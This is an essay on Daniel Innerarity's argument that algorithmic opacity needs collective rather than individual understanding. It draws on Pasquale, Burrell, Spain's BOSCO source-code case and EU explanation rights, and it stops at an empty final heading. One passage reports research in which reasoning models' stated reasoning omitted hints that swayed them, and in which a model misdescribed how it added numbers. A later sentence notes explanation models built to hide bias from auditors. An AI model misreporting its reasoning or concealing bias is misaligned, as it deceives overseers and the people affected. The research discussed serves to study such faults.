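# Daniel Innerarity on the black box society and explainability as a democratic demand

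## The black box society and the question Innerarity asks

Daniel Innerarity's *Making the black box society transparent* (2021) is a short article in political philosophy about automated systems and the people they affect. Software now helps decide who gets a loan, which pupils go to which school and what appears on the first page of a web search, and most of the people affected do not know how. A common response is to demand transparency, so that people can look inside the system. Innerarity treats that demand as a wish to reduce ignorance and asks how far it can succeed. He concludes that these systems are too complex for any individual to grasp, and that people can understand them only together.

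Innerarity, born in Bilbao in 1959, is a professor of political and social philosophy. He is a researcher at the University of the Basque Country with Ikerbasque, the Basque science foundation, and holds the chair in artificial intelligence and democracy at the European University Institute in Florence. Urteaga (2026), in *Reseña de Innerarity, D. (2025). Una teoría crítica de la inteligencia artificial*, also lists his directorship of the Instituto de Gobernanza Democrática and a Spanish national research prize in 2022. Much of his earlier work concerns democracy in societies too complex for anyone to survey, and this background shapes his approach to computing. Innerarity (2025) writes in *Una teoría crítica de la inteligencia artificial* ("A critical theory of artificial intelligence") that philosophers ask what transparency means rather than supply solutions for securing it.

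### A loan application

Someone applies online for a small loan, enters an income, an address and an employer, and a few seconds later reads that the lender has refused. No employee looked at the form. An automated decision system, which is software that turns a person's data into an answer, processed the application. Innerarity (2024) points out in *Defensa y crítica de la gobernanza algorítmica* that some of these systems support a human decision, while others replace it in part or completely.

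The lender can build the system in two ways. In the older way, a programmer writes the rules: refuse anyone who earns less than 1,500 euros a month, refuse anyone who has missed two payments in the past year. Anyone who reads the program can find the line that produced the refusal. In the newer way, engineers collect the records of past borrowers, including whether each one repaid, and run a procedure that adjusts a set of numbers (the model's weights) until the model's estimates fit those records as closely as possible. For a new applicant the model might then estimate an 18 per cent chance of default, and the lender might refuse everyone above 15. If the model has five weights, an analyst can still tell what counted against the applicant. If it has millions, and each affects the result only in combination with the others, nobody can read them and find a reason to give the applicant. Frank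 Pasquale, an American law professor, quoted an admission of this in a 2016 blog post. Someone had asked the head of the lending start-up Affirm why the company had made a particular loan. "I wouldn't know," he answered. "Our math model says [the borrower's] OK."

The contrast between written rules and learned weights is easy to exaggerate, because a program with enough hand-written rules, patched over the years by people who have since left, can also become impossible for its owners to understand. An essayist in Eurozine recalls a conversation that *Der Spiegel* published in 1987, in which the magazine's editor Michael Haller said that even the programmers who had written complex operations often couldn't understand them. Haller said people then fell back on the "black box" model and only asked what came out when they put this or that in.

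Haller's usage is the standard one. A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose workings are hidden from them or beyond their understanding. This condition is generally called opacity, and Innerarity also writes of "non-transparency". Transparency means opening the code, data, rules or use of a system to inspection. Explainability is the capacity of the system, or of the people who run it, to give a particular audience reasons it can follow for a result. The loan shows why both words are needed. A lender could be transparent by publishing every weight in its model without the applicant learning anything. It could also keep the model secret and still tell her, truthfully, that two missed payments made the difference. Usage in the field is looser, and Andrés Páez notes that there is no standard definition of a transparent algorithm.

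### Pasquale's account of secrecy

The phrase "black box society" comes from Pasquale, who spent ten years on a book of that title about American finance and internet companies. In Joseph and Pasquale's *Interview on Black Box Society* (2014), he traces the project to "a contrarian hunch about search engines" in the early 2000s, when the main policy question seemed to be how to keep the law from hindering Google.

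In *The Black Box Society*, Pasquale (2015) uses "black box" to mean both a recording device, like the one in an aeroplane, and a system whose workings are a mystery. He thinks citizens now live with both, because companies record them ever more closely and they cannot find out what happens to the record. He compares this to a one-way mirror: firms know the small details of people's daily lives, while people know next to nothing about how firms use that knowledge in decisions about them.

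He follows the pattern through three sectors. Under reputation, he describes a borrower who loses hundreds of thousands of dollars to a bad credit score without learning how it was calculated, and a worker whom an analytics firm rates as "high cost" without telling her. Under search, he asks why YouTube, which Google owns, consistently beats other video sites in Google's results. As long as the ranking method is secret, nobody outside the company can tell whether it ranks sites in good faith or favors its own. His most political example comes from finance. In 2008 the Federal Reserve rescued the banks on secret terms, and journalists did not uncover the full scale of the rescue until late 2011, well after Congress had debated and passed banking reform, so voters had no informed say in that reform.

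Pasquale distinguishes three ways of keeping information hidden. "Real" secrecy is a physical or technical barrier, such as a lock or a password. Legal secrecy is a duty of silence, like the one that forbids bank employees to talk about customers' balances. Obfuscation is used when secrecy has already failed, as when a firm answers a request for information with 30 million pages to overwhelm the investigator. All three produce opacity, which Pasquale defines as "remediable incomprehensibility". In a note, he distinguishes opacity from mystery, the irremediably unknown, which nobody can solve. He is interested in ignorance that somebody arranged, or at least benefits from, and that somebody else could therefore undo.

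The mathematician Cathy O'Neil, who was then writing her own book on harmful algorithms, observed in mathbabe's *The Black Box Society by Frank Pasquale* (2015) that Pasquale's subject was secrecy as a means of power, whereas hers was the models. Alan Rubel, in a scholarly review, found a broader complaint in the book, that the algorithms in these industries are some combination of too powerful, too crude and too obscure. Disclosure alone would solve only the last of these problems.

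Pasquale would not disagree, since he does not think disclosure is enough. He calls transparency "an interim step on the road to intelligibility" because when regulators make financiers disclose, the financiers respond with transactions so complicated that the disclosure is useless. He therefore wants regulators to limit complexity where it brings no substantial gain in efficiency, and he suggests that some transactions too complex to explain to outsiders should perhaps not exist. He wants independent reviewers to be able to understand important decisions about financial and communication infrastructure soon, while the general public would get its record over years and decades. He also proposes public alternatives in search and finance. His goal is what he calls an intelligible society, in which, according to the summary of his book, the key decisions of the most important firms are fair,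 non-discriminatory and open to criticism.

Critics replied that the goal was unrealistic because some systems are too complicated for even their makers to understand. Pasquale answered them in a 2016 post for a project at the London School of Economics. He argues that even if nobody can trace a system's computation, regulators can still check which data went in and forbid lenders to use health records. Lawmakers can restrict where anyone may use such systems, for instance by withholding some licences and privileges from banks that cannot give customers a narrative account of their loan decisions. Courts can judge the results by asking whether refusals fall more heavily on some groups than on others.

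### The article and the chapter

Innerarity opens the 2021 article by claiming that the spread of smart devices makes the whole of society largely unknown to the people in it, and that the call for transparency comes from a desire to reduce this ignorance. He first distinguishes types of non-transparency, reasoning that nobody can judge a remedy without knowing which type it is meant to address. He then sets out the limits of transparency in dealing with smart devices and turns to the alternative strategy of explainable artificial intelligence, the attempt to build systems whose decisions come with reasons. He ends with his conclusion about collective understanding. *Making the black box society transparent* is only seven pages long (*AI & Society*, volume 36, number 3, pages 975 to 981; online since 5 February 2021), so each step is brief.

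Four years later the same sequence reappears, at six times the length, as chapter 8 of *Una teoría crítica de la inteligencia artificial*, which won the Eugenio Trías essay prize. In the preface, dated November 2024, Innerarity says he wrote most of the book over the previous four years while holding the Florence chair, so the article belongs to the beginning of that work. He does not say there that he built the chapter on the article, but he probably did, since both move from types of opacity to what an algorithm shows and hides, then to explainable AI, and then to understanding as a matter between people.

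The longer version contains a good deal that the article's summary doesn't mention. A section on "the submissive user" comes before the types of opacity, which now have names: intentional opacity, which someone chooses; objective opacity, which comes from technical complexity; and emergent opacity, which arises as a system changes in use. The discussion of limits covers two "myths", of exclusivity and of visibility, and the point that an algorithm has many authors. The closing pages on collective understanding deal with the overloaded individual, resignation and trust.

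The title also changed. The article's title is about making a society transparent, while the chapter's is about how much opacity artificial intelligence requires and can bear, which allows that the right amount may not be zero. In the chapter's first pages, which Urteaga quotes, Innerarity describes a society full of devices and codes "whose working is unknown to us, partially or totally". He still calls for a new architecture of justification and control that would allow people to examine automatic decisions and review them critically.

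### What Innerarity takes from Pasquale

The article's title repeats that of Pasquale's book, and Innerarity's essay *Defensa y crítica de la gobernanza algorítmica* quotes Pasquale's remark that "authority is increasingly expressed algorithmically". Pasquale makes the remark in a passage about recommendations and rankings, which are the business of private companies, but Innerarity applies it to government, quoting it directly after claiming that governing is already largely an algorithmic act. This wider use is consistent with Pasquale's own view, since he chose the word "society" over "economy" because he thought the line between state and market was fading.

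A fuller comparison has to draw on what each author writes separately. They differ most over where the ignorance comes from. For Pasquale, what people do and do not know about the social world depends on social arrangements, above all on law, and we should ask who benefits. Innerarity treats chosen secrecy as one of three kinds of opacity and gives it about three pages of the chapter, roughly as much as he gives to technical complexity. In the introduction to the 2025 book he goes further and writes that the ideology of algorithmic reason is less a matter of deliberate concealment than of unreflectiveness, in which people stop asking what kind of rationality they are dealing with and whether there is another. Whistleblowers can expose what someone has hidden, but they have nothing to leak when the problem is unreflectiveness.

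Pasquale and Innerarity therefore doubt transparency for different reasons. Pasquale fears that firms will find ways around it. Innerarity thinks that individual citizens would be unable to follow even honest and complete disclosure, and that disclosure can leave the political question unaddressed. One of his examples is the system that assigns pupils to schools in New York. Its designers can give priority to the wishes of individual families or to a balanced social mix in each school, and there are good reasons for both. Publishing the algorithm would show which aim they had chosen but not which aim to prefer, and Innerarity wants the people affected to debate that choice. He makes a similar point about search engines. Even if a search service were transparent and free of discrimination, a private company would still control public access to information. Pasquale shares this worry about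 concentrated power, and his proposal for public alternatives in search responds to it.

Pasquale's 2016 post is harder for Innerarity to answer. If regulators can govern a system by its inputs, permitted uses and results, it is not obvious why citizens need to understand it, collectively or otherwise. Pasquale's approach works well for harms visible from outside, such as a pattern of refusals that falls on one group. It works less well for inputs, as Pasquale partly admits when he writes that "big data proxies can frustrate accountability". A lender that obeys the ban on health records may still give its model a list of pharmacy purchases, and the model may infer from it much of the information the ban was meant to exclude. To find that out, somebody has to study how the system combines its data, which a refused applicant could not do even with a copy of the code.

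## Kinds of opacity and the limits of disclosure

Innerarity distinguishes intentional, objective and emergent opacity. A borrower who is refused a loan may not understand the decision because the lender keeps its model secret (intentional), because the model is published but too complex for anyone to understand (objective), or because the model has changed since an engineer worked out how it operates (emergent). Disclosing the code would do a lot to reduce secrecy but very little to make a complex model understandable. If the model has changed, the code would help only if it were the version running on the day of the refusal.

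### Causes and remedies

Opacity is intentional when somebody has the missing knowledge and withholds it. The lender's managers may want to protect a trade secret, stop applicants from tailoring their answers to the model, or just avoid awkward questions. Withholding the knowledge gives the lender an advantage over applicants, competitors and often regulators. The remedy is simple in principle, because a statute, a court order or a leak can give the knowledge to those who lack it.

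With objective opacity, even a system's makers may not understand it. A judge can order a company to hand over a model's ten million weights, but the company can't provide an explanation it doesn't have. The remedy therefore has to come when engineers choose the design. *The Tyranny of Data?* (2016) recommends models that people can interpret easily, and concedes that these might be less accurate. Engineers can't decide alone how much accuracy a welfare office should give up for an interpretable model, because that is a question about values.

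*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) describes an extreme case of emergent opacity, in which a system is authorized to rewrite its own program while it operates, so nobody can be certain afterwards what code was running. Much simpler systems can have the same problem. For example, a lending model might have only five weights, which any analyst can read, but adjust them every night to the latest repayments. An applicant refused in March who complains in June will get an explanation of a different model unless the lender has kept the March weights. Even a developer who understood the system perfectly at launch can lose track of it. Record-keeping (dated copies, logs, regular audits) helps, as does a rule that the system may change only after a review.

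The distinction between intentional and objective opacity is not very firm. A bank that picks a model nobody can interpret, when an interpretable one would have worked nearly as well, has in a sense chosen opacity. It can also use complexity as an excuse to keep information secret. Pasquale's proposal to limit complexity rests on the suspicion that companies do such things. Innerarity's classification has to allow for this too, because otherwise a company could present its own decision as a technical fact by buying more complex software.

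### Burrell's three forms

Jenna Burrell, then at the University of California, Berkeley, had already proposed a classification that later writers often use. In *How the machine thinks* (2016) she distinguishes three sources of opacity: secrecy by companies or states, technical illiteracy, and the nature of machine learning and the scale at which it is useful. She reached her view of machine learning partly by running code herself. One of her examples was a small neural network for reading handwritten digits, built from layers of numerical units with adjustable weights. A person tells an 8 from a 1 by its loops and strokes, but the network had not divided the task into parts like these. Another was a spam filter that adds up a weight for each word. Anyone can read those weights, but the sum doesn't resemble the reasoning of a person who recognises a confidence trick from the story in the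 message.

Burrell's category of secrecy matches Innerarity's intentional opacity, and her machine-learning opacity covers most of what he calls objective opacity. Innerarity adds a category for systems that change in use but has none for illiteracy, which Burrell includes. Illiteracy depends more on the person than on the program, since a programmer may easily read code that means nothing to someone without training. To address it, *The Tyranny of Data?* suggests stronger education in computational thinking and independent experts to advise the people affected. Education would help less if Innerarity is right that no individual can grasp these systems. Everyone would then normally be illiterate outside their own narrow field, and expert advice would matter more than education.

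Burrell distinguished the forms of opacity because each calls for its own remedy. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) applies this idea to AI governance, distinguishes six forms, and places the limit of disclosure at the point where the supervised party can adapt to supervision. One of the six arises when the European Union leaves the detail of its AI Act to the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, whose committees turn legal norms into technical ones. Disclosure is a partial remedy there, because an open standards process would restore some democratic input. Adaptability to supervision is a different criterion from Innerarity's, since a very complex program may give the same results whoever inspects it, and a company may rewrite even a simple program after the inspectors leave.

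### What publication leaves out

Innerarity names two myths in his chapter, exclusivity and visibility. The myth of exclusivity is perhaps easiest to understand as the belief that whoever holds the code has all the missing knowledge. The myth of visibility is the belief that seeing a thing means knowing it. Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford object to this second belief in *Seeing without knowing*, where they list ten limits of the ideal of transparency.

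Innerarity also describes algorithms as social and dynamic. The loan example shows their social side, because the lender could have approved the applicant with the same model by setting its threshold at 20 per cent instead of 15. That threshold may appear only in a manager's memo, so even a perfect reading of the model's weights would miss the decision that mattered most to her. Algorithms also change, so a published copy starts to go out of date on the day of publication, which Ananny and Crawford count as a separate limit. Multiple authorship adds another difficulty, because a credit bureau supplies the data, an outside firm writes part of the software, and the lender's managers set the threshold. Each can describe its own part honestly without anyone describing the whole or accepting responsibility for it.

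Several of Ananny and Crawford's limits concern what happens after publication. Disclosure changes little if the audience has no power to impose consequences. It can expose vulnerable people to harm, and it can bury the important document under a mass of trivial ones. It often presumes that each citizen will find, interpret and act on the information alone, like a careful shopper. It doesn't reliably produce trust. Ananny and Crawford also object to treating complete secrecy and complete openness as the only options, and they observe that professionals tend to decide what outsiders see. They propose looking across a system, at the people and institutions it connects, instead of only inside it.

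Most of these limits are things that can go wrong with disclosure, so they support improving it as much as reducing it. Marking each published copy with its date deals with information going out of date, and a regulator with the power to fine deals with the lack of consequences. The technical limit is harder to fix, because better publication won't help if nobody can understand the system.

### Democracy as watching

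Innerarity's doubts about transparency extend beyond computers to democratic politics. In *How much transparency do our democracies require and tolerate?* (2021), he describes contemporary democracies as observation societies and takes the steep rise in the demand for transparency as evidence. He objects to "a purely ocular conception of democracy", which reduces citizens to spectators. Spectators can catch a minister in a lie and later vote against the minister, but watching does not involve proposing an alternative, bargaining over it or taking part in the decision.

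Innerarity also examines the side effects of transparency. A familiar example from the wider debate is negotiation, where party leaders who work out a budget on camera have more reason to repeat their positions than to concede anything. He concludes that the duty of transparency should be balanced against other democratic values that deserve equal weight.

The argument applies only partly to software. Ministers speak less candidly when they are being recorded, but a program with fixed rules runs the same way whether or not anyone is watching. The remaining side effects of disclosure come from people, such as applicants who learn to game the rules or attackers who look for security weaknesses. The objection that transparency only lets people watch applies much better, because publishing New York's school-assignment algorithm would not give families a say in its aims.

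### The BOSCO case

A Spanish dispute over a discount on electricity bills, the *bono social*, gives these doubts a practical test. A household applies to its electricity supplier, which checks whether the household counts as a vulnerable consumer using BOSCO, a program belonging to the ministry for ecological transition. The program is connected to databases of tax and social-security records. Within five working days the supplier sees whether the applicant meets the requirements. In September 2018 Civio, a Spanish foundation that campaigns for open government, asked the ministry for the program's technical specification, its test results, its source code (the instructions as programmers write them) and any other document that would show how it worked.

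The ministry did not answer, and Civio complained to the national transparency council. In February 2019 the council ordered the ministry to hand over everything except the code, according to the case history in the judgment of Spain's Supreme Court (Tribunal Supremo, *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025*, 2025). The council rejected the ministry's claim that national and public security justified secrecy, because the ministry had barely argued for it, but accepted that intellectual property protected the code. Civio's *Transparency of public-sector algorithms at stake* (2025) calls the intellectual property claim an excuse. Civio did receive a functional analysis, which described what the program did and how, and a set of test cases, which listed applicants' possible situations and the program's response to each.

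Civio told the Supreme Court that the program wrongly denied widows the discount and asked large families for consent that the law did not require. Civio knew of both errors without having the code, and argued that the code would show whether there were more.

A trial court had answered in 2021 that the two documents already showed how the system worked and whether it worked correctly. But a specification describes what a program should do, and test cases cover only the situations the testers thought of, so the two together can't guarantee that the program works correctly in every case. Suppose the law grants the discount to every large family, but a programmer makes the program ask for consent before applying that rule. If all the test cases include consent, the program will pass them and still deny the discount to a family that leaves the consent box empty.

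The government's other main argument was security. An official responsible for the computing warned that an attacker who studied the code might find a "zero-day" flaw, one that the defenders don't yet know about. The attacker could then reach records of applicants' income, disability or status as victims of gender-based violence, or use the ministry's machines to mine cryptocurrency. The Audiencia Nacional, which heard the appeal, accepted the warning in April 2024 and also upheld the intellectual property claim. The danger deserves to be taken seriously, and it is the kind of harm to vulnerable people that Ananny and Crawford have in mind.

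Both lower courts added that BOSCO was only a tool, that a public body made the legal decision, and that a dissatisfied applicant could challenge it in the ordinary way. Civio replied that the regulations left no place for an official, so the program itself decided. The regulations seem to support Civio here. Under the rules that the Tribunal Supremo reproduces, the supplier must reject an application when the program cannot complete its check, and must pass on the reason that the program returned. The trial court had believed that the applicant would instead be asked for documents.

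On 11 September 2025, nearly seven years after the request, the Supreme Court upheld Civio's appeal and ruled that the state should provide the code. It weighed the competing interests under Spain's transparency law, which allows limits on access only if they are justified and proportionate in the particular case. OBSERVACOM's *Spanish Supreme Court recognizes the right to access the source code* sums up the principle that the state cannot invoke intellectual property to prevent public scrutiny. Wisner Glusko, in *The Impact of the Bosco Case*, sees the ruling as consolidating algorithmic transparency in cases that affect social rights and vulnerable people.

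Disclosure can help a great deal in a case like this one, where secrecy is the main obstacle and programmers have written the rules down. BOSCO turns published regulations into code, so a competent reader can compare the two. Civio's *Towards transparency of automated decisions* argues that without transparency nobody can audit such programs, identify their errors or prevent arbitrariness, which seems right for BOSCO.

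The case counts against a general scepticism about transparency. It also suggests a gap in Innerarity's classification, which distinguishes kinds of opacity but doesn't cover how often each occurs. If most of the programs that governments use to grant benefits resemble BOSCO, then secrecy is the problem that citizens will meet most often, and probably the easiest to fix. The case is still consistent with his view, because his distinction between the kinds implies that disclosure should work here. The court also did the sort of weighing that he recommends, and decided in favour of transparency. A widow whom BOSCO had turned down could hardly have done what Civio did, which took a lawyer, technical knowledge and nearly seven years. *Transparent to whom* concludes that nobody can hold algorithms accountable without a critical audience, and Civio supplied one in this dispute.

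The ruling's limits fit his doubts more closely. It rests on a right of access to public information, so the refused borrower cannot use it against a private lender. Nor can anyone learn from the code whether the conditions for the discount are fair. The remedy also depends on how the ministry built the program. At the hearing in July 2025, Civio narrowed its fallback request to the part or line of the code that produces the decision, so that it could compare that code with the legal criteria. If the ministry had trained a model on past applications instead of writing rules, Civio might have found no such line even with every file the ministry owned.

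## From individual explanations to collective understanding

When a refusal cannot be traced to a single line of code, explainable artificial intelligence offers two ways to give reasons for it. Engineers can build a model simple enough for people to read, or they can keep a complicated model and explain its results afterwards.

### A score and its explanations

Suppose a lender rates applicants with this formula:

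score = 2 × income (in units of 10,000 euros) − 3 × missed payments

The lender accepts anyone who scores 4 or more. An applicant with an income of 30,000 euros and one missed payment scores 2 × 3 − 3 × 1 = 3, so the lender refuses her. Anyone who has the formula can work out that an applicant needs an income of 20,000 euros with no missed payments, 35,000 with one, and 50,000 with two.

Now suppose the lender keeps the formula secret, or uses a network with millions of weights. It can still explain its decision by rerunning the model on altered data. With an income of 35,000 euros the applicant would have scored exactly 4, and with no missed payment she would have scored 6, so either change would have got her the loan. Computer scientists call such statements counterfactual explanations. Pamuk notes in *Beyond Transparency* that they are easier to obtain from an opaque model than a reliable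 account of all its variables, and that a lender can give them without revealing the model. A useful one describes a small change that the person can make. The applicant can't undo a missed payment, so the lender should probably tell her about the income.

Another common method divides the result among the inputs by comparing the applicant with a reference person. Suppose the reference person earns 40,000 euros, has never missed a payment and scores 8. The applicant scores 5 points lower, 2 because of her income and 3 because of her missed payment, so the missed payment looks like the main reason for the refusal. If the reference person earns 50,000 euros instead, the gap is 7 points, 4 of them due to income, and income looks like the main reason. Both calculations are correct, and the lender chooses the reference person.

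None of these explanations justifies counting one missed payment as heavily as 15,000 euros of income. The two counterfactuals even obscure this ratio. An applicant who learns that either 5,000 euros more income or a clean record would have been enough may conclude that the two are worth about the same, although with a clean record she could have earned 10,000 euros less and still got the loan. If she found out the ratio, the lender could answer that it best fitted the records of past borrowers. That explains where the number came from, but people can still disagree about whether a payment missed during a hospital stay should count like any other.

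Pamuk's main worry about counterfactuals is the power they give to whoever selects them. The applicant has to take the advice on authority, since she sees neither the reasons for the decision nor the alternatives the lender left out. Pamuk imagines a child-protection system that advises parents to turn up to appointments on time, give up alcohol or move house if they want to keep their child. Parents would have little choice but to comply, even where the advice made no sense to them. They would gain some power over the outcome, but, as Pamuk puts it, "empowering subjection is still subjection". Their compliance would also make the system's predictions more accurate, and the system therefore harder to reform.

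Pamuk is writing about governments, and a borrower can usually try another lender. But switching lenders helps less if the others buy their scores from the same agency.

### A right to an explanation

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a credit agency's score in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22) on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the agency, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, found her not creditworthy enough. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved", which the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) guarantees in such cases. The agency objected that it had a trade secret to protect. A federal court ruled against the agency, but the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the judgment, decided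 that the agency had already done enough, although it had told her nothing further. She appealed to an administrative court in Vienna, which referred questions to the Court of Justice.

The Court held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because an ordinary person could not follow them. The Court suggested that the agency might instead tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, so the lender in the example could meet much of its duty with the sentence about 35,000 euros. The explanation is meant to let her use another right under the GDPR, to express her point of view and contest the decision. The sentence about income helps her do that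 if the lender has recorded her income wrongly, but much less if the record is right and she thinks the weighting is unfair.

The Court ruled that a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the disputed information to the relevant supervisory authority or court, which weighs the interests on each side and decides how much the applicant may see. Austria could not keep a rule that normally denied access whenever a trade secret was at risk. The company can no longer decide alone what stays secret, but the applicant may still never see the formula.

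Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a separate right for people whom a decision affects significantly, and in their view harmfully, if it relies on one of the Act's listed high-risk systems, such as those for assessing creditworthiness. They can ask the organisation that used the system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The GDPR's rules on automated decisions mainly cover decisions made without meaningful human involvement, whereas Article 86 also applies when an employee makes the decision with a system's help. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. It would probably not have helped the applicants BOSCO refused, because the Act's definition of AI is not meant to cover programs that only carry out rules written by people.

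Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. On 27 July, an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus came into force, postponing the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The earlier date applies to the listed systems that Article 86 covers. Article 86 is in the chapter on remedies, separate from those duties, so the right has arguably existed since August 2026. But it applies only to high-risk systems, and a company could argue that no system counts as high-risk until the postponed rules apply. Until December 2027, a refused borrower therefore has a stronger claim under the GDPR.

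### Whether the explanation matches the model

The Court asked for the principles *actually* applied. An explanation produced afterwards may not meet that standard, because it often comes from a second, simpler model fitted to the first one's results. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued that such an explanation cannot be completely faithful to the original model, because it would then be equivalent to that model and the lender could use it instead.

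In *Does Explainability Require Transparency?*, the sociologist Esposito (2023) thinks this is less of a problem than it seems. Esposito draws on Niklas Luhmann's theory of communication, in which thoughts do not pass from one person to another, and each participant constructs a meaning from what the other says. When people explain what they did, they do not reveal how their neurons worked, and they usually put the explanation together afterward. The listener needs only enough to respond or object. Esposito asks why anyone should demand more from a machine. On this view, engineers do not have to simplify an accurate model. They can train it, or a second program, to answer a particular audience's questions.

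This is a good account of how explanations work between people who can keep asking questions, but the refused borrower may get only one message, from a company that would like the matter closed. If that message is clear but wrong, she will object to the wrong thing. Suppose the lender's model relies on her postcode, but the lender mentions only her income. She understands the explanation and can even reply to it, so the communication has succeeded by Esposito's standard. Esposito grants that a successful explanation does not guarantee responsible use, but treats that as a separate question.

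Research on language models, the systems behind chatbots, gives some idea of how far an explanation can depart from the process it describes. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at an answer, such as a remark that a professor favoured it. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 per cent of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how an older Claude model added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. Asked how it had got the answer, the model described the standard school method of adding the units and carrying the one.

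These models are well over a year old, and credit scoring systems differ from chatbots. Still, the results are a reason not to accept a fluent explanation as evidence of how a system reached its decision. They also show that specialists can sometimes check such explanations, since Lindsey and colleagues found the mismatch by examining the network itself. This work, known as interpretability, has since become more promising. Many researchers had believed that a single neuron, one of a network's small computing units, usually mixes unrelated concepts, so reading neurons one by one would be hopeless. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026), Anthropic found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. This weakens the claim that nobody can understand anything inside such systems. It does little for the applicant directly, because she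 would need one person to examine the system and another to turn the findings into a reason she could dispute.

### Overload, resignation and trust

In the 2025 book Innerarity moves from explainable AI to collective understanding by way of the overloaded individual, digital resignation and digital trust.

The applicant becomes overloaded when she has to deal with more than one system. Her bank, phone company and employer may each send her a short, true explanation, but checking them would take time and training, and she would have to start again whenever a model changed. Even if she checked every explanation, she would miss facts about a system that don't appear in any single case. Suppose seasonal workers miss more payments because their wages arrive irregularly. Each worker who is refused learns, correctly, that a clean record would have been enough. Only someone who collects the refusals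 can see that the formula excludes a whole occupation.

A designer might respond by giving people controls as well as explanations. König (2022), in *Challenges in enabling user control over algorithm‑based services*, examines this idea for recommender systems, such as the filters that select news on social media. The user of an adjustable filter has to decide how much diversity or negativity she wants and express it in quantities the program can process. The user of an assistant that looks for meeting requests in emails has to choose between more missed meetings and more false alarms. König describes this as "a sort of psychometric test that users administer to themselves", and points out that companies already measure people a great deal. Feeling in control is also weak evidence of having control, since König cites research in which even placebo controls could make users more satisfied.

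König leaves out credit scoring because the lender makes the decision about the borrower, who has no settings to adjust. But if people struggle to control a service that is supposed to work for them, they are unlikely to do better against a lender's model. König also expects regulators and civil society to do most of the testing and auditing of such systems, which is close to Innerarity's conclusion.

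In 2019, Nora Draper and Joseph Turow introduced the term "digital resignation" for the condition of people who want to control what companies know about them but feel unable to. They argue that companies encourage it. If Innerarity is right about the limits of individuals, resignation is a fairly reasonable response to an impossible task, and telling people to read the terms more carefully will not end it. It is still harmful, because a company whose customers have given up has little reason to change its formula.

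The alternative to resignation is trust, which Innerarity had already connected with the growth of knowledge in *La sociedad del desconocimiento* (2022), "The society of unknowing": "The more we know collectively, the less self-sufficient we are individually". In principle anyone can repeat a scientific experiment, but in practice laypeople have to trust the scientists, and they cannot always do so reasonably, for instance when scientists disagree in public. Since people cannot avoid trusting, the question for Innerarity is whether they trust reasonably. By this standard, the loan applicant may rely on a formula she has never seen if competent people without a stake in the lender's profits have examined it and she would hear about any fault they found.

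Several institutions would have to share this work. A data protection authority can obtain the formula, and auditors can run it on thousands of applications. A consumer association can collect refusals and take a case to court, as Civio did over BOSCO, and journalists can inform people who did not know they were affected. Parliament can then debate whether lenders may weigh one missed payment so heavily. HIIG, a Berlin institute for research on the internet and society, finds that current frameworks for explainable AI concentrate on individual interests and suggests a "public advocate" to bring in collective ones.

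It is harder to say whether this amounts to collective *understanding*. Malfatti, in *Understanding phenomena*, distinguishes the claim that members of a group with a good division of labour can reach a level of understanding that none of them would reach alone from the further claim that the group itself understands something. Innerarity's argument seems to need only the first, more modest claim: the auditor understands the statistics, the judge understands the law, and each has grounds for relying on the other.

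Even in this modest version, dividing the work helps only when the knowledge exists but is scattered among many people, or when one person has no time to gather it. If nobody knows why a network with millions of weights refused an applicant, an authority, a court and a newspaper cannot supply the reason by pooling what they know. They can establish whom the network refuses and decide whether to allow that, as Pasquale recommends, but they depend on interpretability researchers for the reasons inside the network. Innerarity's thesis therefore works better for the complexity that comes from organisations and sheer numbers than for the opacity of the model itself.

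### Explanation as a cover for secrecy

Critics of the draft AI Act objected that a company decides what outsiders hear when it explains its system, whereas disclosed documents let them draw conclusions the company would not like. This objection applies to the whole move from transparency to explanation. Different explanation methods can identify different factors as decisive for the same result, so a company can pick the most convenient one. Researchers have also shown that someone can deliberately build an explanation model that hides a system's bias from auditors. The explanation may then seem to make disclosure unnecessary, which gives the company a better justification for keeping its trade secret.

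The critics cited the European Central Bank as a precedent. Under pressure to be more open, the bank resisted giving access to raw information and argued that transparency also meant structuring information so that the public could understand it. The critics saw the same tendency in the draft Act, which let companies provide most of the information about their own systems and gave the people affected no right to information. Article 86, added later, partly addresses this lack of rights. But the organisation that made the decision also provides the explanation, so the main objection still applies.

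Innerarity has a fairly good answer. Explanation is meant to deal with complexity, and a company that keeps a readable formula secret cannot use complexity as an excuse. The remedy for intentional opacity is still disclosure. Collective understanding also requires more visibility than individual explanation does, because an auditor or a journalist cannot work from a sentence about 35,000 euros. Innerarity does not offer explanation as a substitute for openness. The report UNESCO commissioned from him on AI and democracy recommends encouraging transparency and explainability together, according to IndiaAI's *UNESCO report proposes recommendations for democratic governance of AI*.

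The answer is weaker on who gets to look. Under the *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* ruling, a judge or an official may read the formula in confidence and then decide that the applicant may not see it. The AI Act likewise gives supervisory authorities access to much of the information and requires them to protect trade secrets. A few people would then understand the system, and everyone else would have to trust them with no way to check their work. Innerarity could reply that trust can be reasonable without everyone seeing everything, but the authority must publish enough of its findings for an outsider to notice a mistake. In the example, those published findings would have to include the 15,000 euros.

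## Whether democratic legitimacy requires explanation

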